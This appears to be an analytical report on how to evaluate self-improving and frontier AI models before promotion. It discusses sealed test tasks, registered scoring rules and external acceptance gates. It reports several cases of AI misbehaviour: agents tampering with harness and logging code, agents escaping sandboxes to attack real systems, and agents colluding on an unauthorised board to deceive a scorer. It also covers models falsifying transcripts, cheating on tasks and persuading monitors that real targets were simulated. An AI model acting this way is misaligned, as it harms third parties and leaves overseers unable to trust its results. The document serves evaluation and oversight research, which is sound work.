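Hashes and signatures protect a result only after the harness has produced it, so if the agents can edit the harness, they can change the result before it is protected. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) gives an example in which two lines in an otherwise useful change replace the measured accuracy with 1.0 just before the program saves it, so a tamper-evident log would preserve the altered score.

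The study covers agents that improve themselves by rewriting their own harness and keeping the versions that score well. It defines tampering as an edit that breaks a rule the harness should follow, for instance that a record must match the result it represents or that no required test may be missing. Such an edit counts as tampering whether or not the agent meant to cheat or gained anything by it.

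To test how well AI models detect such edits, Wang and colleagues built examples with known answers. They took real changes recorded in three systems and had a language model, GPT 5.6 Sol, insert one to five pairs of edits into each. In each pair, one edit broke a rule and the other seemed to serve the same purpose in the same place without breaking it. The test set contained 1,765 samples in which an auditor had to judge a marked piece of code, and 1,801 in which it had to find the tampering on its own.

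Claude Opus 5 was the most accurate at judging the marked code, with 90.4 percent correct. Searching for the planted edits was harder. GPT 5.6 Sol found 86.7 percent of them and wrongly flagged 9.3 percent of the harmless edits, while the weakest of the eight models found only 24.8 percent of the planted ones. A small model trained for the task found 83.4 percent but also flagged 81.2 percent of the harmless edits, which makes it nearly useless on its own.

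For the real runs of five systems, Wang and colleagues used GPT 5.6 Luna, which had found 74.9 percent of the planted edits at about a thirtieth of Sol's cost. It reported tampering in every system:

| System | Iterations with a finding | Findings per iteration | Findings in the final best agent, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | Ancestry not traceable |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
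| DGM | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |

Four of these search for better agents or workflows. ScientistOne is an automated research system that changes its workspace and not its own harness.

These percentages come from one AI auditor, Luna, and Wang and colleagues checked only a sample by hand. Luna wrongly flagged 6.3 percent of the harmless planted edits. At that rate, a change with ten harmless edits would have a 48 percent chance of at least one false alarm. Ordinary edits probably trigger fewer false alarms, since the planted ones were designed to resemble tampering. Luna also misses about a quarter of the real cases. The evidence that tampering occurs in such systems seems strong, but the exact rates are uncertain.

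The last column matters most for promotion. In HyperAgents and DGM, edits from the first ten iterations were still present in the final agents after 80 to 100 iterations. A board that examined only the last change before promotion would miss those early edits. In DGM, 30 percent of the findings concerned the code that records results, and 22 percent of all findings involved something missing from a required set. An agent that edits such code can make a log incomplete without changing any stored entries.

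*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which tasks in a poisoned benchmark led HyperAgents to add an instruction to skip a security check on web connections. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark. Pu and colleagues conclude that when a system changes how it improves itself, its developers must reassess the safeguards too. They also warn that a system able to modify its auditing procedures may undermine later oversight.

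Any change to the logging code should trigger a new test of what the log captures. The evaluator could start 50 small jobs whose content it knows and check whether all 50 appear. A log that misses 6 percent of such jobs would pass this test less than one time in twenty. The jobs have to look like ordinary work, because agents that recognise them could log them carefully and skip others. The board should treat the period between the change and the new test as unverified, even if the log passes.

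### Anthropic's search through old test runs

Stored records can reveal events that nobody noticed when they happened. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own cybersecurity tests for runs in which Claude had reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the review of 141,006 runs. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and by the next day had identified three incidents across six runs.

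All three incidents happened in test environments run by Irregular, an outside company that works with Anthropic on such evaluations. Claude's task was to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompt stated that Claude had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the companies had left the connection open without either knowing. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then concluded that the target was real and stopped.

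The earliest of these runs dated from April, so the evidence had been in Anthropic's files for months. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic concedes that it and Irregular could have checked the internet connections before the tests and read the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

The review also missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic disclosed it in September. The July scan had relied on an AI agent's search, which overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while gathering transcripts for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first pass flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access,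 such as public addresses, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

Anthropic had therefore kept the record of the January run, but that record was not among those selected for review. A promotion board that receives a clean review should ask how the reviewer chose the records, and ideally someone else should choose them. Here, preparing the files for an outsider was enough to expose the omission.

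Anthropic also used the stored transcripts to correct its own explanation. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had said it believed the targets were simulated. For the September assessment, Anthropic restarted the models from chosen points in the transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. Mythos 5 continued its attack when the signs of a real environment became clearer, and stopped only when they were unambiguous. Anthropic now says the model's reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated. It could run these experiments only because it still had both the models and the transcripts, so a log of hashes cannot replace the old checkpoints.

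A transcript may not show what the model was allowed to do. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* mentions a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute had deliberately given it internet access. Web addresses in a transcript look the same whether internet access was deliberate or accidental, so the log of each test should include the access the model was supposed to have.

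### Who can read the log

People cannot read records on this scale. Reading the 9.2 million flagged transcripts at one minute each would take one person about 77 years of full-time work. AI models have to do most of the reading, and their mistakes may not be random.

Anthropic tested several monitors on the three main incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught the behaviour. Other new monitors, which read a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's argument that the environment was a simulation. A monitor based on a similar model might be especially likely to accept such an argument, which is a reason for the board not to make model A the only reader of model B's log.

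In Anthropic's experiments, other copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise a real system when they saw the results of the original copy's commands one at a time, without the earlier context. An AI reader could therefore partly remedy the problem by examining the actions and their results before reading the model's explanation. It would lose some context and probably raise more false alarms, which people would have to sort out.

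When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risks in 2025, it saw unredacted material, including a draft of an internal review. It also asked Anthropic to complete a checklist of assumptions on which its assessment was likely to depend, but it could not publish the answers. Under such an arrangement, other readers must trust the one outsider who can check the developer. The agreement for METR's investigation of the four incidents goes further in one respect by letting Anthropic's employees share confidential information with METR.

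Some of the secrecy protects third parties. Anthropic held back most of the incident transcripts because they could expose the organisations that Claude had attacked. A full log of model B might contain customers' messages, personal details in the training data and methods that a competitor could copy. Cankaya's closed computers would let an inspector's program search such material inside the developer's building and report only whether it found a violation. The inspector could not browse the log and notice something that nobody had thought to search for.

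The developer may also have to delete part of the record for privacy reasons. If a customer withdraws permission to keep a conversation, the developer can erase the text and leave its hash in the log, and all proofs about the other entries will still work. But under Cankaya's rules, the developer would fail a later challenge to that hash because it could no longer produce the text. The board would need a separate rule that allows such deletions but limits their number and requires a signed reason for each. Otherwise, a developer could use privacy as an excuse to remove a failed test.

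## What makes a test task sealed

The value of model B's result on the evaluator's 300 tasks depends on who could have seen the tasks before the test, and when. If a task was in B's training data, B's score partly measures memory. If the developer's staff saw the tasks, they could have picked the checkpoint that happened to do best on them.

### Public, private, held-out, fresh and sealed tasks

| Kind of task | Who could have seen it before the test | What could still go wrong |
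|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone, including programs that collect training data | The model may have trained on the task and its answer |
| Private | People its owner chose, possibly including the developer | The developer may have trained on it or used it to compare versions |
| Held-out | Possibly the developer, which did not train on it or choose between versions with it | The only evidence may be the developer's word |
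| Fresh | Nobody before a known date | Anyone may have seen it after that date |
| Sealed | Only its authors and the evaluator, who enforce the secrecy until testing ends | An insider may leak it, or it may resemble older material |

The kinds overlap, and a task can move from one to another. The developer's own suite of 500 tasks is private but not held-out, because the developer used it to choose B from 30 checkpoints. A task the evaluator writes the day after B's weights are final is fresh, so B cannot have trained on it. If the evaluator then posts it online, it becomes public and may end up in model C's training data.

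Whether a task is sealed also depends on whose model takes the test. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, nearly all unpublished, from the research organisation Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems, owns them, and has the statements and solutions of all but 50. The Decoder reports that OpenAI agreed verbally not to train on them. OpenAI may well have kept this agreement, but nothing enforces it, so for an OpenAI model the 250 problems it has are held-out at best. The other 50 are closer to sealed. If an OpenAI model did much better on the 250 than on the 50, outsiders would have reason to ask why.

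### Evidence that models have seen the tasks

Cruz and Aji (2026), in *LLM Olympiad*, cite two older findings. In 2024, researchers wrote GSM1k, a new set of school mathematics problems designed to match GSM8k, a well-known public set. Some models in the Phi and Mistral families lost up to 13 percent in accuracy on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorized the old ones. The second finding is that companies privately tested up to 27 variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes, and published only the best. Even if none of the 27 had seen a test question, the best variant's score would be partly due to luck.

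Newer models have the same problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines a public set of 500 programming tasks taken from open-source projects. In each task, a model reads a description of a fault and changes the code, and hidden tests check the change. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 could see the original human fix, so another model checked that it had not revealed too much. For some tasks, each of the three questioned models could reproduce the fix or the exact wording of the description. Gemini did so for one task after seeing only its ID number.

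Recall of this kind can raise a score. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description did not ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a later version of the software. A capable programmer without that memory would probably have failed the task.

### The sealing protocol

Cruz and Aji propose a language-model contest based on the International Mathematical Olympiad, where competitors know the rules in advance but not the problems. They have not yet run one, so the evidence supports the need for such a contest but does not show that it works.

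The organisers first publish a syllabus covering the form of the inputs and outputs, the limits on time and length, the tools a model may use, and how scoring works. It leaves out the types of task, so a developer cannot prepare its model for, say, extracting facts from reports. The organisers then ask the public for tasks. Each author supplies a problem, a way to score it, and an account of where the material comes from and why it is new. To prevent conflicts of interest, authors may not enter a model in the same round. A small committee selects the tasks and checks them for near-copies of existing material, ambiguous wording and loopholes in the scoring.

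Next, the committee puts the tasks and the scoring code into an encrypted archive and publishes its hash. This stops the organisers from quietly replacing a task after they have seen the answers, but a committee member could still send the archive to a friend at the developer without changing the hash.

Developers must freeze their models before anyone reveals a task. They can give the organisers a package to run, or they can provide access to an endpoint and commit to not changing the model it serves. An endpoint is a network address that accepts tasks and returns the model's answers. A developer can still build 27 variants, but it has to choose one without knowing which does best on the sealed tasks.

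The organisers then run every model with the same harness and follow rules set in advance for timeouts, retries and repeated runs. If they find a fault in the scoring, they disclose it, correct it and run all the models again. Afterwards they release the tasks, the scoring code and the harness so that outsiders can check for errors and overlap with training data.

Model B's timetable leaves enough time for a sealed test. Cruz and Aji allow four to six weeks to collect tasks, another four to select and seal them, and one or two to run the test. The evaluator will need new tasks for model C if it releases these, and keeping them secret for reuse would also make them less effective as a test over time.

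Cruz and Aji concede that sealed tasks can still overlap with training data through copies or paraphrases, so they call a good result stronger evidence, not proof. They also trust endpoints less than models that the organisers run themselves. A company could send difficult tasks to a stronger model behind the same address, and the organisers could not detect this from a promise about versions. Asking the same question twice may expose a model that changes during the test, but probably not a substitute that the developer uses consistently.

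### Two parties with secrets

B's developer would be reluctant to send its weights to the evaluator, because they cost a great deal to make and anyone who stole them could run B. The evaluator does not want to send its tasks to the developer, which could train on them. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this the mutual privacy problem. They give each party a private set P, which it wants to hide from the other, and a required set R, which it needs from the other. With M for the model's owner and E for the evaluator, the problem exists when both of these hold:

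P(M) ∩ R(E) ≠ ∅ and P(E) ∩ R(M) ≠ ∅

Each side needs something the other wants to keep secret. The developer may want to check that the evaluator stays within agreed limits and handles its access securely, and those checks can let it see the tasks even if it doesn't need to read them.

Today the evaluator usually sends tasks to a model running on the developer's machines, so the developer receives every task and could store it. Some companies offer not to keep customers' data, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify this. The makers of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, had the same worry, so they tested OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set and withheld their fully private one.

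Evaluators have also had little power to demand better terms, because testing is voluntary and a developer can refuse it. Making tests a condition of promotion would give evaluators more power, since a developer that refused them could not promote its model. But Bucknall and colleagues also warn that a badly written legal requirement could force developers to give access that puts the weights at risk.

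One solution is a trusted intermediary, such as a government institute, that receives both B and the tasks, runs the test and reports the result. This needs no new technology, but both sides have to trust the intermediary to protect their secrets and report honestly. The developer also has to give up some control, which Bucknall and colleagues expect to be politically difficult.

The evaluator could also run the tasks on a disconnected machine in the developer's building. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, prefer on-site testing for security but consider it impractical without an international authority, because governments may suspect foreign evaluators of spying. That objection is weaker when the evaluator and the developer are in the same country. The evaluator would still have to trust the developer's machine not to keep a copy of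 the tasks, so it should at least take the disks away afterwards.

Cryptography might replace some of this trust. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with data it cannot read, so B could in principle answer tasks that stay hidden from its developer. In March 2025, Tlaie and Farrell judged this technique far from ready for modern language models. Zero-knowledge proofs, which researchers have also applied to audits, let a developer show that a statement about its model is true without revealing the model. But the designs Bucknall and colleagues reviewed let the developer see the whole test, and these researchers knew of no work that could prove an endpoint's operator was keeping no record. Encryption also can't show that the developer supplied B's weights and not another model's, so the evaluator would still have to compare hashes.

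Bicakci's design uses trusted execution environments, also called secure enclaves. The developer would load encrypted weights into an enclave, and the evaluator would load encrypted tasks into the same one. Each would release its key only after checking the processor's signed report, and only the scores would leave the enclave. Tlaie and Farrell considered enclaves the most promising technical option but did not know whether they could handle models with billions of parameters. Bucknall and colleagues describe an early demonstration that could run only benchmarks and had to reveal the model's architecture to the evaluator. Testing B on research engineering would be harder, because B needs to write files and run programs for hours, and all the tools for doing so would have to be inside the enclave.

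Both parties would have to trust the chip's manufacturer, whoever reviewed the software, and the people with physical access to the machine. Tlaie and Farrell mention that attackers can infer secrets from a machine's power use or timing, though they associate such attacks with the best-resourced states. For a decision on B within three weeks, an intermediary or a disconnected machine on site seems more realistic.

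The parties also have to decide how much to hide. Cruz and Aji would publish the scoring rules, whereas Bucknall and colleagues see reasons to keep even the methods and metrics from the developer. They cite Volkswagen, whose cars recognised the official emissions test from signals such as speed and steering wheel position, and changed how their emission controls worked. Volkswagen might have found this harder if it had known less about the procedure. An AI developer wouldn't need software to detect a test, because it usually knows when one is taking place and controls the model.

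Secrecy can also make a test worse. After METR, then called ARC, tested an Anthropic model, Anthropic said it could have helped the evaluators find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues would rather tell evaluators more about the model than tell the developer more about the test, even if evaluators then spend time rediscovering what the developer already knows. For B, the evaluator could keep the types of task secret but publish the scoring rules, which would prevent arguments after the result.

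### Keeping the tasks from the model under test

Even if the developer never sees a task, B receives it during the test and, if it has tools, may find the answer instead of working it out. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis dropped the coding test SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' stored histories. Those histories came with the tasks, so keeping the tasks secret before the test would not have prevented the copying.

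A much more serious case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string as proof. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They found ways around both restrictions, and some broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on an unauthorised message board, of which about 700 took part in the attack.

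METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal the answers. Many had already obtained the right string illegitimately. They expected the scorer to check how they got it as well, and they looked for ways to deceive it. OpenAI had not included this check, so the string alone would have earned them the points.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more weight on the answers and calls agents' attempts to look up solutions online a primary driver. But it also says that in many cases agents continued the attack days after finding the correct string, because of what they believed about the scorer. That supports METR's reading, at least for those agents. An evaluator that protected only the answers would leave agents with a reason to attack the scoring code. Stating the scoring rule in each task might remove some of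 that motive, though an agent that cannot solve its task could still try to cheat.

The incident also made other tests less secret. According to OpenAI, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol copied some private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset, where later models could encounter it. METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, though always on a small scale. A harness should therefore keep its own record where the agents cannot reach it.

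For B's test, the evaluator could give each task its own disconnected machine, wipe everything between tasks and keep the scorer elsewhere. Before starting, it should also try to reach the internet from those machines to confirm that they are disconnected. Anthropic's test environments had an open internet connection for months while the prompts stated that there was none. If the test takes place in the developer's building, the evaluator also has to protect the tasks from model A, because A's agents work on the company's machines and may have access to the storage that holds the tasks.

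Faulty tasks probably made the July incident worse. Before it, 198 of the 898 tasks (22 percent) had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. METR says the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually received a task that was accidentally impossible.

### Errors that secrecy can hide

Errors in a sealed task can go unnoticed because few people can read it. In January 2026, Epoch AI found faults in two problems of FrontierMath's hardest tier, one in the scoring and one in the problem itself, and adjusted the models' scores (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*). In May, it announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems (*FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*). The corrected version, released on 12 June, addressed errors in 42 percent of the original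 350 problems, with 135 corrected and 12 removed (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*). Expert mathematicians had written and vetted these problems, and companies had been reporting scores on them.

However, publishing tasks does not guarantee that anyone will find the errors. When OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified in February, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks. In July, OpenAI withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimated that about 30 percent of the public tasks were broken. An automated filter had flagged 286 of them. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks (27.4 percent), and human engineers found 249 (34.1 percent). Some tests rejected correct solutions because they required details the task never mentioned, and others accepted incomplete solutions. Some task descriptions left out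 requirements or misled models.

The evidence shows that experts can miss many errors in both secret and public tasks. It doesn't show that secret tasks contain more errors, because the 42 percent and the 30 percent are not quite comparable. Epoch AI counted every problem that it corrected or removed, and some of its corrections may have been minor. Public tasks do have the advantage that OpenAI could carry out its audit without asking the owner for access.

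Broken tasks can also inflate a model's score. The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro was 80.3 percent, or about 587 tasks, but the AI-assisted review found only 531 sound tasks. A model with that score must therefore have passed at least 56 broken ones. Some of these probably had tests that were too weak, and on others the model may have guessed or remembered what the tests required.

Errors in test tasks matter for promotion if they change the comparison between A and B. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that Epoch AI's corrections raised scores but left the ranking of models broadly similar. But Cruz and Aji mention that Llama 405B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made equally many errors on the original GSM8k, while on a cleaned version Llama made eight times as many as Claude.

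Suppose 90 of the evaluator's 300 tasks reject every correct answer. If A solves 61 percent of the other 210 and B solves 68 percent, A gets 128 tasks right and B gets 143. B's lead shrinks from seven percentage points to five. Now suppose the evaluator built some of the broken tasks from public code, and those tasks accept only the original solution. If B remembers that solution for ten of them, it leads by 25 tasks instead of 15, though it is no better at research engineering than before.

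The evaluator can reduce such errors by having a second group, bound by the same secrecy, solve the tasks before the test. AI models can also help, and OpenAI says they have recently made faults easier to find. But sending the tasks to a commercial model would reveal them to the company that runs it, so the evaluator would have to use a model it can download and run on its own machines. After the test, the evaluator can release the tasks for others to check, though by then the board may already have promoted B.

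### Hard cases

Sealing a task's content does not stop the developer from training on its format. If the evaluator writes 300 new tasks that look exactly like those in SWE-bench Verified, the developer could already have trained B on thousands of similar exercises. Such tasks can still expose memorised answers, as GSM1k did. They are less useful for showing that B is better at research engineering in general, because A may have had less practice with the format. Under Cruz and Aji's rules, the types of task would also be secret. The evaluator could include several unfamiliar types and report the results for each type separately.

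**A task that model A helped write.** If the evaluator asked A for help through the developer's endpoint, the task was on the developer's machines before the test and is not sealed. If the evaluator used a separate copy of A on a disconnected machine, nobody at the developer saw the task, so it may be sealed. It would still be a poor choice, because A also generated part of B's training data, and B could have trained on something very similar without any leak. This may explain B's large lead on the tasks that A wrote for the developer's suite. The evaluator should leave A's tasks out of the main score, or at least report them separately.

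Whether a task sent once through the developer's servers stays sealed for model B depends on the order of events. If the evaluator tests model A through the endpoint in week ten, the developer could use the tasks in the remaining two weeks to improve B or to choose between its checkpoints. The developer can do neither if it has already frozen both models and committed to their hashes, although it could still substitute another model during the run unless an enclave or a similar check prevents this. For model C, the same tasks are held-out at best, because C's developer has had the chance to copy them and the evaluator has only the developer's promise that it did not.

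## How sealed results become a promotion decision

Suppose the evaluator runs both models on the 300 sealed tasks. A solves 183 (61 percent) and B solves 204 (68 percent), the same rates as on the developer's own suite. The promotion board can't decide from these scores alone, because a different rule on cheating or a different set of tools could change them, and B's lead of 21 tasks may be partly luck. Anyone who settles these matters after seeing the scores can do so in B's favour, perhaps without meaning to.

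### How to score cheating

METR usually reports a model's 50 percent time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. When it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways from the same data:

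| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR counts cheating as failure by default, so it did not have to choose a rule after seeing Sol's results. It still considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating attempts is less neutral than it looks, because it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide.

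The choice can also change how models rank. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of both. A board choosing between Sol and Mythos could therefore reach opposite decisions from the same runs.

The right rule depends on what the board wants to know. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for judging whether B does research engineering better than A, because a trick that fools a test is useless in real work. The same rule could be risky for judging whether B is capable enough to be dangerous, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it, and a mark of zero would hide that.

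Suppose model B cheated on 15 of its 204 solved tasks and model A cheated on 3 of its 183. If these count as failures, B's lead shrinks from 21 tasks to 9, or three percentage points. The evaluator also has to decide in advance who judges borderline cases. The wording of the tasks needs to stay fixed too, because METR believes prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

### How the harness changes the score

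ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that a model must work out without instructions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra's best score was 62.7 percent with the Standard harness and 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed for the model. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7 percent even when its reasoning effort was set to "none".

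Astra's score in the Standard harness also varied with reasoning effort, from 17.5 percent at low effort to 62.7 percent at maximum. More effort did not always cost more, and the adapter runs were cheaper at every setting. The test budget therefore has to include the effort setting as well as a limit on time or money.

ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses because the Standard harness compares models under the same minimal conditions, while the adapter measures what a model can do with its own company's tools. Readers can easily mix up the two scores. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison was with Astra's 62.7 percent on that harness.

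The adapter's features were already in dispute before Astra's release. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that staff, puzzled by Sol's low score, looked through some of its attempts and found that the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages when the history grew long. When they kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

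OpenAI's argument is reasonable, because ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex use the same two settings. But staff looked for a fault because the score was low, and a surprisingly high score would probably not have prompted a search. If a developer corrects only the faults that lower its model's scores, those scores will drift upwards even when each correction is justified.

B's agents will work inside the developer's own software, so the board would learn most from testing both models in a harness close to that software, with the same features switched on for each.

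### Registering the rule

*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) sets out the Discovery Certification Protocol, a procedure for fixing such choices in advance. It is meant for claims that an AI research agent has produced something useful, such as a faster program. Before the agent starts, the parties register the task, model, tools, budget, baseline, stopping rule and statistical analysis. In a formal audit, an independent authority would hold the sealed test and secure the records before the run.

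For models A and B, the registered rule might look like this:

| Question | Rule |
|---|---|
| What counts as the score? | Share of the 300 tasks solved, all with equal weight |
| Which harness? | The developer's agent software, with the same version and settings for both models |
| What budget? | One attempt per task, with the same time limit and effort setting |
| What about cheating? | It counts as failure; two evaluators judge flagged runs without knowing which model produced them |
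| What about faulty tasks? | Evaluators remove them for both models before comparing scores |
| What is the smallest useful gain? | Two percentage points |
| How certain must the board be? | The lower end of a one-sided 95 percent interval must reach that gain |
| What if the result is unclear? | A stays in use |

The evaluator can put the rule in the tamper-evident log, so anyone can later check that it was recorded before the test. The board could still ignore the rule, but it would have to do so openly.

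The smallest useful gain matters because even a real improvement may be too small to justify replacing a model. Ning and colleagues require the lower confidence bound of the improvement, roughly the smallest gain compatible with the data, to be at least the smallest useful gain registered in advance. Suppose A and B disagree on 61 of the 300 tasks, with B alone solving 41 and A alone solving 20. B's measured lead is seven points, and the usual normal approximation gives a lower bound of 2.8 points. B would pass if the smallest useful gain were two points and fail if it were three.

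The decision also depends on the type of bound. For samples of tasks, Ning and colleagues use a stricter interval that does not rely on the normal approximation. With only 300 tasks and these results, the lower bound of that interval would fall below zero, so B would fail. A statistician could defend either method, which is a good reason to choose one before the results arrive.

Registration also has to cover unfinished tests, because a developer could otherwise abandon the ones that begin badly. Under the protocol, every test that starts uses up part of a fixed error budget, even if it ends early. If the budget is 5 percent and the developer splits it equally among five planned tests, each gets 1 percent.

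Registered rules sometimes need correction. In one of the protocol's trials, a pass depended on a corrected implementation of a registered rule about when the agent had to read certain data. Ning and colleagues recorded the original decisions and the later changes, and a board could require the same. Because Ning and colleagues ran the trials themselves, they issued no formal certificates, and the passes are only local results.

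### SEAL: a gate outside the agent's control

The registered rule assumes that someone other than the agent runs the test. A self-improving agent could instead write its own tests and keep any change that passes, which would take less time and fewer resources. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies how well this works and proposes a sealed gate for cases where it doesn't.

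The Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop (SEAL) gate has four conditions. First, the system that runs the agent fixes the test cases, so the agent cannot choose easy ones. Second, the agent never sees the cases or scores, so it cannot adapt to them. Third, the agent learns only whether the gate accepted each proposal, because even a total score could become a new target. Fourth, if the gate rejects a proposal, the system restores the whole previous version, including the agent's old tests.

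The acceptance rule compares the average score of the candidate, c, with the average score of the incumbent, b, on the same sealed cases. The gate accepts the candidate if

c ≥ b − δ, where δ is the larger of a fixed minimum and a set percentage of b.

For example, suppose the incumbent scores 20, the fixed minimum is 0.5 and the percentage is 5. Then δ is 1, and the gate accepts any candidate that scores at least 19, so a candidate does not have to be better than the incumbent. The agent can still use its own tests to find faults, but no longer to decide which version to keep.

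Guo and colleagues also derive a limit on any gate that uses only evidence the agent can see. Call the chance of rejecting a good candidate α and the chance of accepting a bad one β. A gate accepts good candidates with probability 1 − α and bad ones with probability β. The difference between these two probabilities cannot exceed the amount by which the evidence itself differs between good and bad candidates. This amount, known as the total variation distance or TV, runs from 0 for identical evidence to 1 for evidence that separates the two kinds perfectly. So 1 − α − β ≤ TV, or

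α + β ≥ 1 − TV.

Suppose 60 percent of good candidates and 40 percent of bad ones pass all of the agent's own tests, and the gate has no other evidence. The distance is 0.2, so the two error rates must add up to at least 0.8. A gate that accepts every candidate with clean tests reaches that limit, because it rejects 40 percent of good candidates and accepts 40 percent of bad ones. A stricter or more lenient gate would lower one error rate only by raising the other.

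An agent's own tests can still be useful despite this limit. If they separate good and bad candidates by 0.9, the two error rates might add up to as little as 0.1. An outside test helps only if it measures something relevant that the agent's tests miss.

### What happened in Breakout

Guo and colleagues tested the gate on Atari games. In each of ten rounds, a language model edited a game-playing program and the tests for it. The model's weights did not change. The researchers then measured how well the program played under hidden conditions, such as when the game sometimes repeated the previous move.

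Without a gate, the agents' own tests were almost useless for judging how well their programs played. All 35 combinations of seven models and five games ended with a score of at least 0.70 out of 1 on those tests, but in 15 of them the final program played worse than random play.

The most detailed comparison used Breakout, where random moves score 1.7 and a human reference player scores 30.5. Each figure below is an average over three runs, and the number after ± is half the distance between the best and the worst run:

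| Model | No gate | Gate using the agent's own tests | SEAL | SEAL with scores revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 ± 5.2 | 6.8 ± 2.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 ± 0.8 | 13.4 ± 5.8 | 30.0 ± 9.7 | 28.0 ± 1.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 ± 4.5 | 12.8 ± 9.4 | 13.5 ± 8.9 | 11.4 ± 10.1 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 ± 17.9 | 7.6 ± 3.4 | 35.1 ± 26.0 | 12.7 ± 7.7 |
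| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 ± 2.2 | Ran out of time | 20.9 ± 9.6 | 17.5 ± 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 ± 3.9 | 7.2 ± 0.2 | 15.2 ± 7.6 | 8.3 ± 1.3 |

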